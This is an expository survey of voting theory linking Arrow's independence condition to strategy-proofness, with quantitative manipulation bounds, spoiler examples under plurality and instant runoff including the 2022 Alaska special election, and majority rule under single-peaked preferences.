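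Call x collectively better than y if x wins this lifted election, and do the same for every other pair. The results satisfy Arrow's conditions:

- If every voter ranks x above y, then x is first on every lifted ballot and wins.
- The result between x and y depends only on how voters rank the two. Reshuffling the options underneath does not push the winner below anything, so by monotonicity the winner stays the same.
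- There are no cycles. If x, y and z are all lifted to the top, one of them wins, by the same reasoning as for two. Say it is x. Lowering z cannot hurt x, so x beats y, and lowering y cannot hurt x, so x beats z. In every group of three options, then, one beats the other two.

By Arrow's theorem, this collective ranking has a dictator, and the same voter is a dictator under the original rule. An option that wins an election still wins when voters move it and any one rival to the top of their rankings. The winner therefore comes first in the collective ranking, so it must be the dictator's favourite.

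Man and Takayama use the same lifting method for lists of any length and find that the resulting choices are independent of both infeasible and losing alternatives. A rule that is strategy-proof on every profile therefore meets both Arrow's condition and contraction consistency. Man and Takayama finish with their own theorem that these two conditions and unanimity together imply a dictator.

The proof in the other direction is shorter. Suppose a voting rule elects the top option in a collective ranking that satisfies IIA and responsiveness. Suppose also that x wins when everybody is honest, but a voter who prefers y to x can make y win by lying. Her lie reverses the collective order of x and y, so by IIA it must change how she ranks these two on her ballot. Since her honest ballot ranks y above x, the false one must rank x above y, and by responsiveness that change cannot help y.

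With three or more options and every profile allowed, the correspondence only matches one set of dictatorships with another. But the argument that derives a strategy-proof voting rule from a collective ranking does not assume that every profile is possible, so it also works when voters' preferences are restricted enough for majority voting to avoid cycles.

### Is honesty a reason to want independence?

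Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, thought that the correspondence supplied the strongest reason for wanting IIA. He considered the usual arguments for and against the condition inconclusive because they ignored that voters play a game. A voter who learns that the contest between x and y depends partly on opinions of z can misstate her opinion of z to influence the result. Blin wrote that "one can hardly argue against the desirability of strategy-proofness". According to Eichinger, Satterthwaite also saw the correspondence as a new justification for Arrow's conditions.

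Blin used this idea to defend Arrow's much-criticised story of the candidate who dies after the polling. He agreed that the story has nothing to do with Arrow's IIA if preferences are fixed. But strategic voters may state different preferences depending on who is standing. Removing a candidate can then change the ballots as well as the list of candidates, which makes Arrow's condition relevant again. This defence doesn't quite fit the original story, in which the voters have already cast their ballots.

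Blin also claimed Condorcet as a forerunner. Condorcet broke a ranking x, y, z into three separate statements (x is better than y, y is better than z, x is better than z) and wanted each collective comparison to rest only on the matching statements. According to Blin, he wanted this because he had seen how easily the members of the French Academy of Science could manipulate the Borda count. This reading is plausible, but Condorcet wrote at length about the probability that voters recognise the truth, and Blin had to interpret that search for "true" social preferences as a search for a system nobody could manipulate.

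The logical part of Blin's case is stronger, at least in one direction, because a strategy-proof rule with strict rankings must satisfy independence. Independence does not guarantee strategy-proofness, as a simple rule for two options shows. But Blin found it intuitively clear that a system would be immune to strategy if each pairwise result depended only on preferences over that pair, and he wrongly took the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to demonstrate this.

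Suppose a committee must choose between a and b, and elects whichever option gets fewer votes. No third option affects the result, so the rule satisfies IIA. But if the other members split evenly, a member who prefers a does better by voting for b, because a vote for a would give it the majority and make it lose. The rule is not responsive, since a vote for an option counts against it. Half of the argument from a collective ranking to an honest rule relied on responsiveness.

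Storcken (1995), in *Strategy-proof preference rules*, examined the link for rules that return a whole collective ranking rather than a winner. Such a rule is useful when a group wants to settle its priorities before it knows which options will be available. Whether a voter gains by lying under such a rule depends on which collective rankings she prefers. Storcken assumed that she wants the collective preferences to be as close as possible to her own. He measured closeness by the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs of options on which the two disagree, with a reversal counting twice as much as a change between a preference and a tie.

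He proved that if a rule is strategy-proof in this sense and every collective result is possible, the rule satisfies IIA. It must work like a set of separate committee votes, one for each pair of options, with rules about which groups of voters can win or block each vote. Pairwise majority voting qualifies, so a rule can be strategy-proof in this sense without being a dictatorship. This is possible because the distance is a sum over pairs. A voter who lies about x and y can only push that result away from what she wants, and she gains nothing on any other pair.

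Storcken's theorem gives up consistency by allowing both the voters and the group to have cyclic preferences, and a cyclic result does not determine which option the group should pick. His earlier work with Walter Bossert required strict rankings without cycles from everyone. Under that requirement, with four options and an additional condition, only dictatorships were strategy-proof.

Two of his examples show why the other assumptions matter. An "antidictatorship" reverses one person's preferences and adopts the result. It satisfies IIA, but that person can gain by lying. In the second example, only two collective results are possible, and the rule picks whichever is closer to voter 1's preferences. This rule is strategy-proof because she can't gain by lying, but it violates IIA because the collective order of one pair may reverse when she changes her mind about another. It can be strategy-proof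 without satisfying IIA because it rules out most collective results.

### How much manipulation does dependence guarantee?

The classical theorems show only whether a rule is strategy-proof. Friedgut and colleagues proved a version for three options that measures how often a voter can gain by lying about their preferences.

They assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of a, b and c, independently of the other voters. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture.

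The *manipulation power* of voter i, written Mᵢ, is the probability that, in a randomly drawn profile, she gets a winner she prefers by replacing her truthful ballot with a randomly drawn one.

The *dependence* of the choice between a and b on c, written D(a, b), is the chance that opinions about c decide between them. Two profiles are drawn at random, subject only to the condition that each voter ranks a against b the same way in both, and D(a, b) is the probability that a wins in the first and b wins in the second.

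For n voters, the central lemma is

D(a, b) ≤ 6 × (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ).

If opinions about c switch the winner from a to b in 6 per cent of such draws, the manipulation powers must add up to at least 1 per cent. With a hundred voters, they must average at least 0.01 per cent.

The proof extends the one-voter argument. With the order of a and b fixed on every ballot, each voter can still put c above both, between them or below both, which makes 3ⁿ profiles. Let A be the set of profiles at which a wins, and B the set at which b wins.

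Suppose that a voter lowers c and this takes the election out of A. If the new winner is b, the one-voter argument shows that a voter with one of the two rankings would gain by submitting the other. If the new winner is c and she preferred c to a on her first ballot, she gained by lowering c. If she preferred a to c, she still does after lowering c, so a voter with the second ranking would gain by submitting the first ballot. Every such exit from A therefore means that a voter could gain by lying, and the same is true for B.

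Such exits must exist if A and B each contain at least one profile. Without them, voters could start at a profile in A and move c to the bottom of every ballot, and a would still win. If they did the same from a profile in B, b would still win. But both routes lead to the same profile, which cannot have two winners. Friedgut and colleagues make this argument quantitative by showing that the exits from A and B together number at least the size of A times the size of B, divided by 3ⁿ. The six in the lemma comes from the six possible ballots, since a random replacement has a one in six chance of being the particular ballot that benefits the voter.

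The lemma alone does not rule out a rule with no dependence and no manipulation. For that, they use a quantitative form of Arrow's theorem. Let a rule be at least ε away from a dictatorship, meaning that one would have to change the winner in at least a share ε of profiles to turn it into one. Let each of the three options also win with probability at least ε. Then, for some positive constant C,

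M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C × ε⁶.

If the rule is also neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike, a better bound holds, with another constant C′:

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C′ × ε².

The proof turns the voting rule into a procedure for comparing pairs. Given how every voter ranks a against b, the procedure picks whichever of the two would win more often if voters placed c at random, so it satisfies IIA by construction. If the original rule's dependences on third options are all at most δ, the procedure produces a cycle with probability at most 3√δ. But by quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, that probability is at least proportional to ε³ in general and to ε for neutral procedures. Combining the bounds shows that δ must be at least proportional to ε⁶ in general and to ε² in the neutral case.

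For a fixed ε, the sum of the manipulation powers therefore cannot tend to zero as the electorate grows, and at least one voter must have a power of at least the order of 1/n. Manipulation can still be rare for each voter. Under plurality, for example, a single voter can manipulate only a share of profiles of the order of 1/√n.

The constants are a serious limitation. Friedgut and colleagues describe C as extremely low, so the general bound is meaningful only as a statement about limits. They also give a bound of roughly 10⁻⁸ × ε⁶ / n⁶, which is better for some electorates. With ten voters and ε equal to 0.1, it guarantees a total manipulation power of only about 10⁻²⁰. The constant for neutral rules is more reasonable.

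The bound also depends on the assumption that votes are random. Real voters resemble one another, and for any rule there is some distribution of preferences under which manipulable profiles never occur. The bound also does not show that most voters can manipulate, because it might be that only a few have the opportunity.

Other researchers extended the result to more than three options. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel proved a version for neutral rules with four or more. They pick a voter at random and randomly rearrange four neighbouring options on her ballot. For m options, the rearrangement pays with probability at least

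ε² / (10⁹ × n⁴ × m³⁴).

With ten voters, four options and ε equal to 0.1, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. It mattered to the theorists because it falls only as a power of n and m, whereas an exponential fall would have allowed for rules that are practically immune to manipulation in large elections. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer obtained a success probability of the order of 1/n for a fixed number of options. Their theorem has five conditions, one of them complicated, but covers the Borda count, plurality and several other well-known rules. Mossel and Miklós Rácz later removed the neutrality assumption for three or more options.

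### A floor, not a ranking

The lemma gives only a minimum for total manipulation power, so it does not show that rules which depend more on third options are more manipulable. If one rule has a dependence of 6 per cent and another of 3 per cent, their total manipulation powers must be at least 1 and 0.5 per cent, but the second rule's actual power could still be ten times the first's.

Some extreme rules for three voters and three options show the gap clearly. Under each rule, the choice between any two options is completely independent of the third.

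| Rule | Dependence | Total manipulation power |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's first choice wins | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 1's last choice wins | 0 | 2/3 |
| Of a and b, the one that more voters prefer wins | 0 | 0 |
| Of a and b, the one that fewer voters prefer wins | 0 | 3/4 |

The figure in the last row is easy to check. The other two voters disagree about a and b half the time, and when they do, a voter gains by reversing her order of a and b. A random replacement ballot reverses that order half the time, so each voter's power is one quarter, and the three add up to three quarters.

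Nobody would propose the second or fourth rule, and responsiveness excludes both. For ordinary rules, the minimum is still far below the true value, because the lemma counts only lies that move c and leave a and b alone. A real manipulator may also reverse a and b. The lemma does not directly cover coalitions. Manipulation power differs from the manipulation rate because it counts only random lies by single voters.

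A rule can have low dependence without being absurd. One example is the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and voter 1's favourite if there isn't. Friedgut and colleagues show that its dependence is at most twice the probability that no Condorcet winner exists. With three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, so the dependence is at most 1/9. The lemma therefore cannot guarantee a total manipulation power above 1/54, but the rule's actual manipulation power has to be calculated separately.

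McLean's remark that giving up independence brings "gross manipulability" therefore claims more than the theorems prove. The theorems show that a rule cannot depend heavily on third options without giving some voters a reason to lie about their preferences. Finding out whether the Borda count is more manipulable than plurality requires counting the manipulations under each.

### Candidates who enter or withdraw

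In all these results, the list of options is fixed and voters can lie about their preferences. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) examines candidates who cannot win but can influence who does by entering or leaving the race.

Their theorem concerns procedures that pick one winner from any list of candidates. In an earlier draft, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) call a procedure *candidate stable* if, when every candidate stands, no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. This is contraction consistency applied to removing one candidate from the full list. They also assume that the winner depends only on voters' preferences over the candidates who stand, and that a candidate whom every voter ranks first wins. If there are at least three potential candidates and preferences are unrestricted, only a dictatorship meets all these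 conditions.

The draft illustrates the problem with three voters, who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. They first vote between a and b, and the winner then faces c. Voters who look ahead know that c would beat a in the second round but lose to b. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between c and b, and b wins because two of the three voters prefer b. But if c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. A candidate c who shares the third voter's preferences prefers a to b, and so does better by not standing.

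The problem would remain if voters were sincere. They would choose a over b in the first round and c over a in the second, so c would win. If a withdrew, b would beat c. If candidate a agrees with the first voter, a prefers b to c and now has a reason to withdraw.

Dutta and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to prove this result, but they can't apply it directly, because a candidate-stable procedure need not choose as if it were following a single collective ranking on every possible list. They first show that it does behave that way when all voters agree on which three candidates are best. They find a dictator in those cases, then extend that voter's power to the remaining profiles. Man and Takayama derive the same theorem from unanimity and their two independence conditions, much as they derived Gibbard–Satterthwaite.

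Candidate stability is demanding in that a losing candidate's withdrawal can never change the winner, even to someone she likes less. The draft also considers a weaker condition, under which a candidate can sometimes change the winner by withdrawing, but never to one she prefers. If no candidate is also a voter, this weaker condition leads to a dictatorship as well. The theorem does not show how often candidates would gain by withdrawing, or whether they could do so more often under plurality than under other rules.

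## Plurality and instant runoff: spoilers under two rules

Most complaints about spoilers concern plurality elections, and campaigners in the United States and Britain propose instant runoff as the solution. Under instant runoff, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and pass each of those ballots to the next candidate ranked on it. They repeat this until somebody has a majority. According to Eggers and Bouton (2024), Carl Andræ in Denmark and Thomas Hare in Britain invented the method independently in the nineteenth century, and Australia adopted it for legislative elections in 1918. Americans usually call it ranked choice voting, and Maine and Alaska use it to elect members of Congress.

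Eggers and Bouton describe the kind of spoiler that instant runoff removes. A Republican has 48 per cent of first choices, a Democrat 47 and a Green 5, and the Green's supporters all prefer the Democrat to the Republican. Under plurality the Republican wins. Under instant runoff the Green is eliminated first and those votes pass to the Democrat, who wins by 52 to 48.

This works because the Green is weak. If the candidate who would be eliminated first withdraws before the election, the instant-runoff result stays the same, because officials would have removed that name from the ballots anyway. A spoiler under instant runoff must therefore be strong enough to outlast another candidate.

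### One profile, two winners

Donald Trump is a spoiler under instant runoff in Dasgupta and Maskin's simplified Republican primary. There, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 25 per cent rank Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Instant runoff eliminates Kasich first and transfers his votes to Rubio, who beats Trump 60 to 40. Without Trump in the race, Kasich would beat Rubio 65 to 35.

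| Candidates standing | Plurality winner | Instant runoff winner |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Trump | Rubio |
| Rubio and Kasich | Kasich | Kasich |
| Trump and Kasich | Kasich | Kasich |
| Trump and Rubio | Rubio | Rubio |

Rubio wins under instant runoff but would lose if Trump withdrew, because Kasich beats Rubio by 65 to 35. Instant runoff therefore fails contraction consistency, as plurality does. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same point about plurality with runoff, used in French presidential elections, in which the two candidates with the most votes advance to a second round. With three candidates and honest voters, it gives the same winner as instant runoff, since both rules eliminate one candidate and leave two.

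Different voters can gain by misreporting under the two rules. Under plurality, Rubio would beat Trump if just over 5 of Kasich's 25 percentage points switched to Rubio. But Rubio's supporters also prefer Kasich to Trump, and Kasich would win if just over 15 of their 35 points switched to Kasich. Each group would rather the other compromised. If everyone in both groups switched, Rubio would have 25 per cent, Kasich 35, and Trump would still win with 40.

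Under instant runoff, Trump's supporters are the ones with a reason to lie. Trump cannot win, because he would lose the final count to either rival. His supporters prefer Kasich to Rubio, though, and Kasich would beat Rubio if he survived the first count. Suppose that s points of Trump's voters put Kasich first and Trump second. Trump then has 40 − s and Kasich has 25 + s, so Trump falls into last place when

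25 + s > 40 − s, or s > 7.5.

| Trump's voters who put Kasich first | Trump | Rubio | Kasich | Goes out first | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 25 | Kasich | Rubio 60, Trump 40 |
| 7 points | 33 | 35 | 32 | Kasich | Rubio 60, Trump 40 |
| 8 points | 32 | 35 | 33 | Trump | Kasich 65, Rubio 35 |

The voters who switch still rank Kasich above Rubio. They move only Trump in their rankings, and this changes the winner from Rubio to Kasich. Kasich's supporters can likewise change the winner under plurality by moving only Kasich.

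With three candidates, every spoiler under either rule creates an opportunity of this kind. If removing a losing candidate would change the winner, a majority prefers the new winner to the old one. If everyone in that majority ranks the new winner first, that candidate has more than half of the first choices and wins under both rules.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used instant runoff in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives, held after the incumbent, Don Young, died. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reconstructed the profile from the state's ballot records.

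| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But on the same ballots, Begich led Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He was the Condorcet winner, and Palin was a spoiler, since he would have won if she had not run. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also uses the ballot records and reports that a majority preferred Begich to each of his rivals.

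The head-to-head figures leave out voters who ranked neither of the two candidates. The 21,272 people who listed only Palin could have overturned Begich's lead of 8,408 over Peltola only if about 70 per cent of them preferred Peltola, the Democrat. Of the Palin voters who named a second choice, 90 per cent named Begich.

Palin's supporters were in the same position as Trump's supporters in the simplified primary. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, calculate that if 5,400 of those who ranked Palin first and Begich second had reversed the two, Begich would have won, giving these voters their second choice instead of their third. Even 2,582 switches would have been enough. Each takes a vote from Palin and gives one to Begich, so that number would have put him one vote ahead of her. Begich would also have won if the 5,400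 had stayed at home, because Palin would have finished last and he would still have beaten Peltola.

Peltola would also have won under plurality if everybody had voted for their first choice. But a coalition of at least 16,827 Begich supporters would have had to switch to Palin to stop her. The manipulation rate does not reflect the difference in coalition size, because it depends only on whether some coalition could have succeeded, and one could have under both rules.

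The Alaskan ballots also show that a coalition can manipulate an instant runoff that has no spoiler. Graham-Squire and McCune suppose that 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have been eliminated first with 52,973 votes, and Peltola would have lost to Begich by 87,859 to 85,451 because of the extra support.

If this imagined profile reflects the voters' true preferences, Begich is the Condorcet winner and also wins the instant runoff, so removing either loser does not change the winner. Yet the 6,000 new supporters of Peltola could elect her by listing only Palin, which would keep Palin in the race and eliminate Begich. With three candidates, a spoiler always means that some coalition can gain by voting insincerely, but a coalition can sometimes do so even without a spoiler.

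Begich lost again in November 2022, when all three stood for the full term. He was eliminated before Palin, who then lost to Peltola. According to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023), Peltola was the Condorcet winner this time, so Palin's supporters could not have elected Begich by compromising. In 2024 Begich led on first choices and beat Peltola by 51.3 per cent to 48.7 (Reason, *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin*, 2024).

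Parties can shorten the list of candidates more easily than they can coordinate thousands of insincere ballots. According to the Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026), parties and campaigns in Alaska have sometimes pressed candidates who placed lower in the primary to drop out of the general election. In August 2022, the Republicans needed Palin to withdraw rather than Begich, even though he had the fewest first choices. Without Begich, Palin would still have lost to Peltola by the same margin.

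### Why large coalitions usually fail under instant runoff

Graham-Squire and McCune found such failures to be rare in American elections, and studies of many voting rules have repeatedly found instant runoff to be among the hardest to manipulate. Theorists had trouble explaining this resistance to manipulation because instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner and can make a candidate lose by gaining support, and both faults seem to encourage strategic voting.

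Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, offers an explanation based on a simple model. Each voter has a probability θ of holding one common ranking, with candidate 1 first, candidate 2 second, and so on down to candidate m. Otherwise the voter's ranking is random, with every order equally likely. As long as θ is above zero, candidate 1 almost certainly wins a large election under plurality, plurality with runoff and instant runoff when voters are honest. Durand asks whether the voters who prefer some other candidate can change that result by misreporting their rankings.

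With four candidates and θ = 0.1, candidate 1 has 0.1 + 0.9/4, or 32.5 per cent, of the first choices. The coalition for candidate 2 is everyone who prefers 2 to 1, which is half of the random voters, or 45 per cent of the electorate.

Under plurality the coalition simply votes for candidate 2, who wins by 45 to 32.5. In general this works if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which is the same as θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

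Under plurality with runoff, this plan fails because candidate 1 would reach the second round and win it by 55 to 45. The coalition has to keep candidate 1 out by lifting two others above 32.5 per cent. Candidate 2 gets no first choices from outside the coalition and so needs at least 32.5 points from inside it. A helper, say candidate 3, already has 11.25 points from outside and needs another 21.25. Together they need 53.75 points from the coalition, which has only 45. The same calculation for other values gives a threshold of (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

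Under instant runoff, the coalition must push candidate 1 into last place in some round while candidate 2 is still standing. When k candidates remain, candidate 1 has a share of

θ + (1 − θ)/k,

which is always more than 1/k, the average share. Here it is 32.5 per cent with four candidates left, 40 with three and 55 with two. A candidate with more than the average cannot be last. The coalition cannot reduce this share either. Its members all rank 2 above 1, so none of their honest ballots was counting for candidate 1 in any round that included candidate 2. The threshold is therefore zero.

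| Number of candidates | Plurality | Plurality with runoff | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |

As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate tends to 1 if θ is below a rule's threshold and to 0 if θ is above it. Durand proves that the rate approaches these limits exponentially fast, so the limits soon become good approximations for finite electorates. With four candidates and θ = 0.1, a coalition can almost always manipulate a large plurality election but almost never a large election under the other two rules. All three rules violate contraction consistency, so we cannot tell from a violation alone how often coalitions can manipulate a rule.

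The model assumes that opinion leans towards a single candidate and that the remaining voters differ at random rather than forming rival camps. Alaska's Republicans and Democrats did form camps, and the candidate whom majorities preferred to each rival came third in first choices. In the model, a large electorate with θ above zero almost never produces this outcome. Durand acknowledges that the model misses much of the complexity of real preferences, but reports that a preliminary analysis of another standard model, named after Mallows, gives the same qualitative result for instant runoff.

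### The Super Condorcet Winner

The argument about candidate 1 applies to any profile in which one candidate is above average in every possible round. Durand calls such a candidate a *Super Condorcet Winner*. Write s(c, K) for the number of voters who rank candidate c above everybody else in the list K, and n for the number of voters. Then c is a Super Condorcet Winner if

s(c, K) > n/|K|

for every list K that contains c and at least one rival, where |K| is the number of candidates on the list. For lists of two this is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner. With three candidates there is one further requirement, which is that c must have more than a third of the first choices. Kasich beats both rivals head to head but has only 25 per cent of first choices, and Begich had 28.5 per cent.

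A Super Condorcet Winner c always wins an instant runoff, and no coalition can prevent it. For a rival d to win, c would have to come last in a round that still included d. Everyone in a coalition that prefers d to c already ranks d above c, so their lies cannot lower c's total in that round. That total is above the average, so c cannot come last.

The condition also rules out spoilers. If some of the losers withdraw, c is still above average in every round that the remaining candidates could reach, so c still wins. An ordinary Condorcet winner is not always safe. In the imagined Alaskan profile with 6,000 more supporters for Peltola, Begich wins and nobody is a spoiler, but his 28.5 per cent of first choices is low enough for a coalition to push him into last place.

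A Super Condorcet Winner gives no such protection under plurality. Candidate 1 is one in the example with θ = 0.1, but the coalition for candidate 2 still wins by 45 to 32.5.

Durand found a Super Condorcet Winner in 94 per cent of the profiles in a Netflix dataset and 96 per cent of those in a dataset from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for instant runoff. Instant runoff can resist manipulation without one, but among the profiles where no coalition could manipulate it, 98 per cent of those from Netflix and over 99 per cent of those from FairVote had one. The profiles are not all separate elections, because researchers generated the 10,044 FairVote profiles from only 162 real ones, and the 11,215 Netflix profiles by slightly altering 2,243.

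### When votes are purely random

The thresholds do not determine what happens under impartial culture, where θ is zero, which many theorists regard as close to a worst case. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, show that in a large random electorate, instant runoff resists manipulation by coalitions almost exactly when a Super Condorcet Winner exists.

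The proof shows how a coalition can defeat the honest winner c if c gets less than the average vote when only some candidates remain, say b, c and d. Some members raise b and d on their ballots so that all the other candidates are eliminated first. Other members then even out the votes of b and d so that both finish ahead of c, who is eliminated next. In a random electorate the candidates' totals are so close that a tiny share of the voters is enough. Every possible ranking is held by many voters, so the coalition can consist entirely of people who honestly rank c last and so prefer any other result.

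The manipulation rate then depends on how often a random profile lacks a Super Condorcet Winner. The researchers calculated the limits for large electorates.

| Number of candidates | Instant runoff | Plurality with runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 35% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 88% | 100% |
| 14 | 96% | 100% |

For plurality, the limit is 100 per cent even with three candidates. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved this in 1996 for a family of rules that also includes the Borda count. So instant runoff keeps some advantage over plurality when voters share no common opinion, but the advantage almost disappears when there are many candidates.

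Calculating a manipulation is also hard in principle. Deciding whether anybody can manipulate an instant runoff is NP-complete, and the best exact method takes time proportional to the number of possible rankings, which grows very quickly with the number of candidates. With three candidates, as in Alaska, there are only six complete rankings, so the calculation is easy.

A more serious doubt is whether large coalitions can organise at all. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest reading the manipulation rate as a measure of regret, or how often a group of voters, seeing the result, would wish they had voted differently. Many of Palin's supporters could have felt this regret in August 2022 without having had any realistic chance to coordinate beforehand.

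### What a single voter can expect to gain

A voter controls only her own ballot and fills it in without knowing the others. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki compared plurality and instant runoff from this perspective in a 2024 article, which they summarise in the Journal of Politics piece *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*. They define a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting as the benefit a voter can expect from casting her best possible ballot instead of her honest one.

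They took the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys and calculated this benefit for each person under both rules. They varied how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic. When predictions were fairly precise and few others were strategic, the average gain was about five times as large under plurality as under instant runoff. The gap widened with less precise predictions and more strategic voting.

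When voters' predictions were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could benefit from a strategic ballot under instant runoff than under plurality, although each of them gained less. For some profiles the share was much larger. These opportunities tended to disappear when voters were less certain or others also began to vote strategically.

The simplified Republican primary suggests why strategic voting by others matters. Under plurality, each Kasich supporter who moves to Rubio lowers Kasich's chances and gives his remaining supporters a stronger reason to follow. Under instant runoff, once Trump voters making up 8 points have ranked Kasich first, Kasich wins and the other Trump voters gain nothing by joining them. Trump's supporters also need to know more, because they have to predict who will be eliminated first and who would win each possible final, while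 Kasich's supporters under plurality only have to see that he is third.

The comparison depends on calculated best responses, so it measures incentives rather than how people actually vote. Its main version assumes that voters have the same preferences and candidates under both rules. Eggers and Nowacki report that their main conclusions still hold when the voting system can affect preferences or the number of parties.

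Baltz (2022), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, came to a different conclusion. He derived the probability that one vote changes the winner of an instant runoff and found it very similar to the probability under plurality. He took this to suggest that instant runoff neither raises nor lowers the incentive to vote strategically. But an honest vote can also change the winner, so two rules may give a voter the same chance of deciding an election and still differ in how often she does better by lying. Eggers and Nowacki measured this difference. Baltz also identified "indirect pivotality", where a voter makes one candidate win by ranking another. Peltola's 6,000 imagined supporters would have relied on this effect, since they could elect her only by voting for Palin.

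## Majority rule when preferences contain no cycles

Majority rule, as Condorcet proposed it, elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every rival head to head. It would have elected Nick Begich in Alaska in August 2022. The rule meets Arrow's IIA. It also satisfies contraction consistency, because the Condorcet winner still beats the remaining rivals when one of them drops out.

Majority rule has no winner when voters' preferences form a Condorcet cycle. But if their preferences cannot form a cycle, majority rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and gives voters no reason to vote dishonestly.

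### A left-right example

The best-known preferences of this kind are single-peaked. Suppose that everybody agrees on how the options line up from left to right, though not on which is best. A voter's preferences are *single-peaked* if she likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. Write x < y for "x lies to the left of y", and t for her favourite. Then

- if x < y ≤ t, she prefers y to x;
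- if t ≤ x < y, she prefers x to y.

A voter may rank options on opposite sides of her favourite in any order. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1998, revised 2007) use the example of the American presidential candidates of 2000, who were, from left to right, Ralph Nader, Al Gore, George W. Bush and Pat Buchanan. A voter who likes Gore best may put either Nader or Bush second, but she is very unlikely to put Buchanan above Bush, who is closer to Gore.

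Here are five imaginary voters with single-peaked preferences.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nader | Gore | Bush | Buchanan |
| 2 | Gore | Nader | Bush | Buchanan |
| 3 | Gore | Bush | Nader | Buchanan |
| 4 | Bush | Buchanan | Gore | Nader |
| 5 | Buchanan | Bush | Gore | Nader |

From left to right, the voters' favourites are Nader, Gore, Gore, Bush and Buchanan. The middle one, or median, is Gore, who beats Nader by 4 votes to 1 and Bush and Buchanan by 3 to 2 each. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite always wins. The middle voter and everybody to her left prefer the median to any option further right, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options further left.

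Officials can therefore find the Condorcet winner by asking each voter for her favourite and electing the median favourite, which is called the *median rule*. Voter 5 would like a winner further to the right, but her vote already counts on the right of Gore, so naming Bush instead of Buchanan changes nothing. If she and voter 4 both named Nader, they would elect Nader, whom they both rank last. Voter 1 would like a winner further to the left, but if she named Buchanan, the median would move right to Bush. If a voter's lie moves the median at all, it moves it away from the side she prefers. According to Weymark (2011), Duncan Black showed that majority voting selects the median and that it is strategy-proof.

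Other rules are also strategy-proof for these preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only voters' favourites. In a version of his result given by Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, a rule that treats n voters alike and elects any candidate who gets every vote is strategy-proof exactly when it elects the median of their n votes and n − 1 fixed extra ballots. With five voters and four extra ballots for Nader, the median is always the leftmost favourite. This rule, which elects Nader in the example, is strategy-proof and satisfies contraction consistency, but it favours candidates on the left.

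Majority voting can also elicit honest votes when the voters, rather than the options, can be placed in order. Saporiti and Tohmé prove that when preferences are single-crossing, the median rule resists manipulation by individuals and groups, whatever policies are on offer. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line such that, for any two policies, those who prefer one all stand on the same side of those who prefer the other.

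### Why only majority rule qualifies

Dasgupta and Maskin looked for every rule that combines the two properties. In their 2020 article they fix a set of permitted rankings and ask which voting rules meet the following conditions when all voters' preferences come from that set:

- if everybody prefers x to y, then y does not win when x is available;
- the rule treats all voters alike;
- the rule treats all candidates alike;
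- there is a single winner, apart from rare exact ties;
- the rule satisfies contraction consistency;
- no coalition can gain by misreporting.

They assume that no voter is indifferent between two candidates, and that the electorate is so large that ties have negligible probability. A set of permitted rankings contains a Condorcet cycle if it includes the orders xyz, yzx and zxy for any three candidates x, y and z. They prove that majority rule meets all the conditions if and only if the permitted rankings contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that any rule that meets the conditions on a set of permitted rankings must agree with majority rule on that set.

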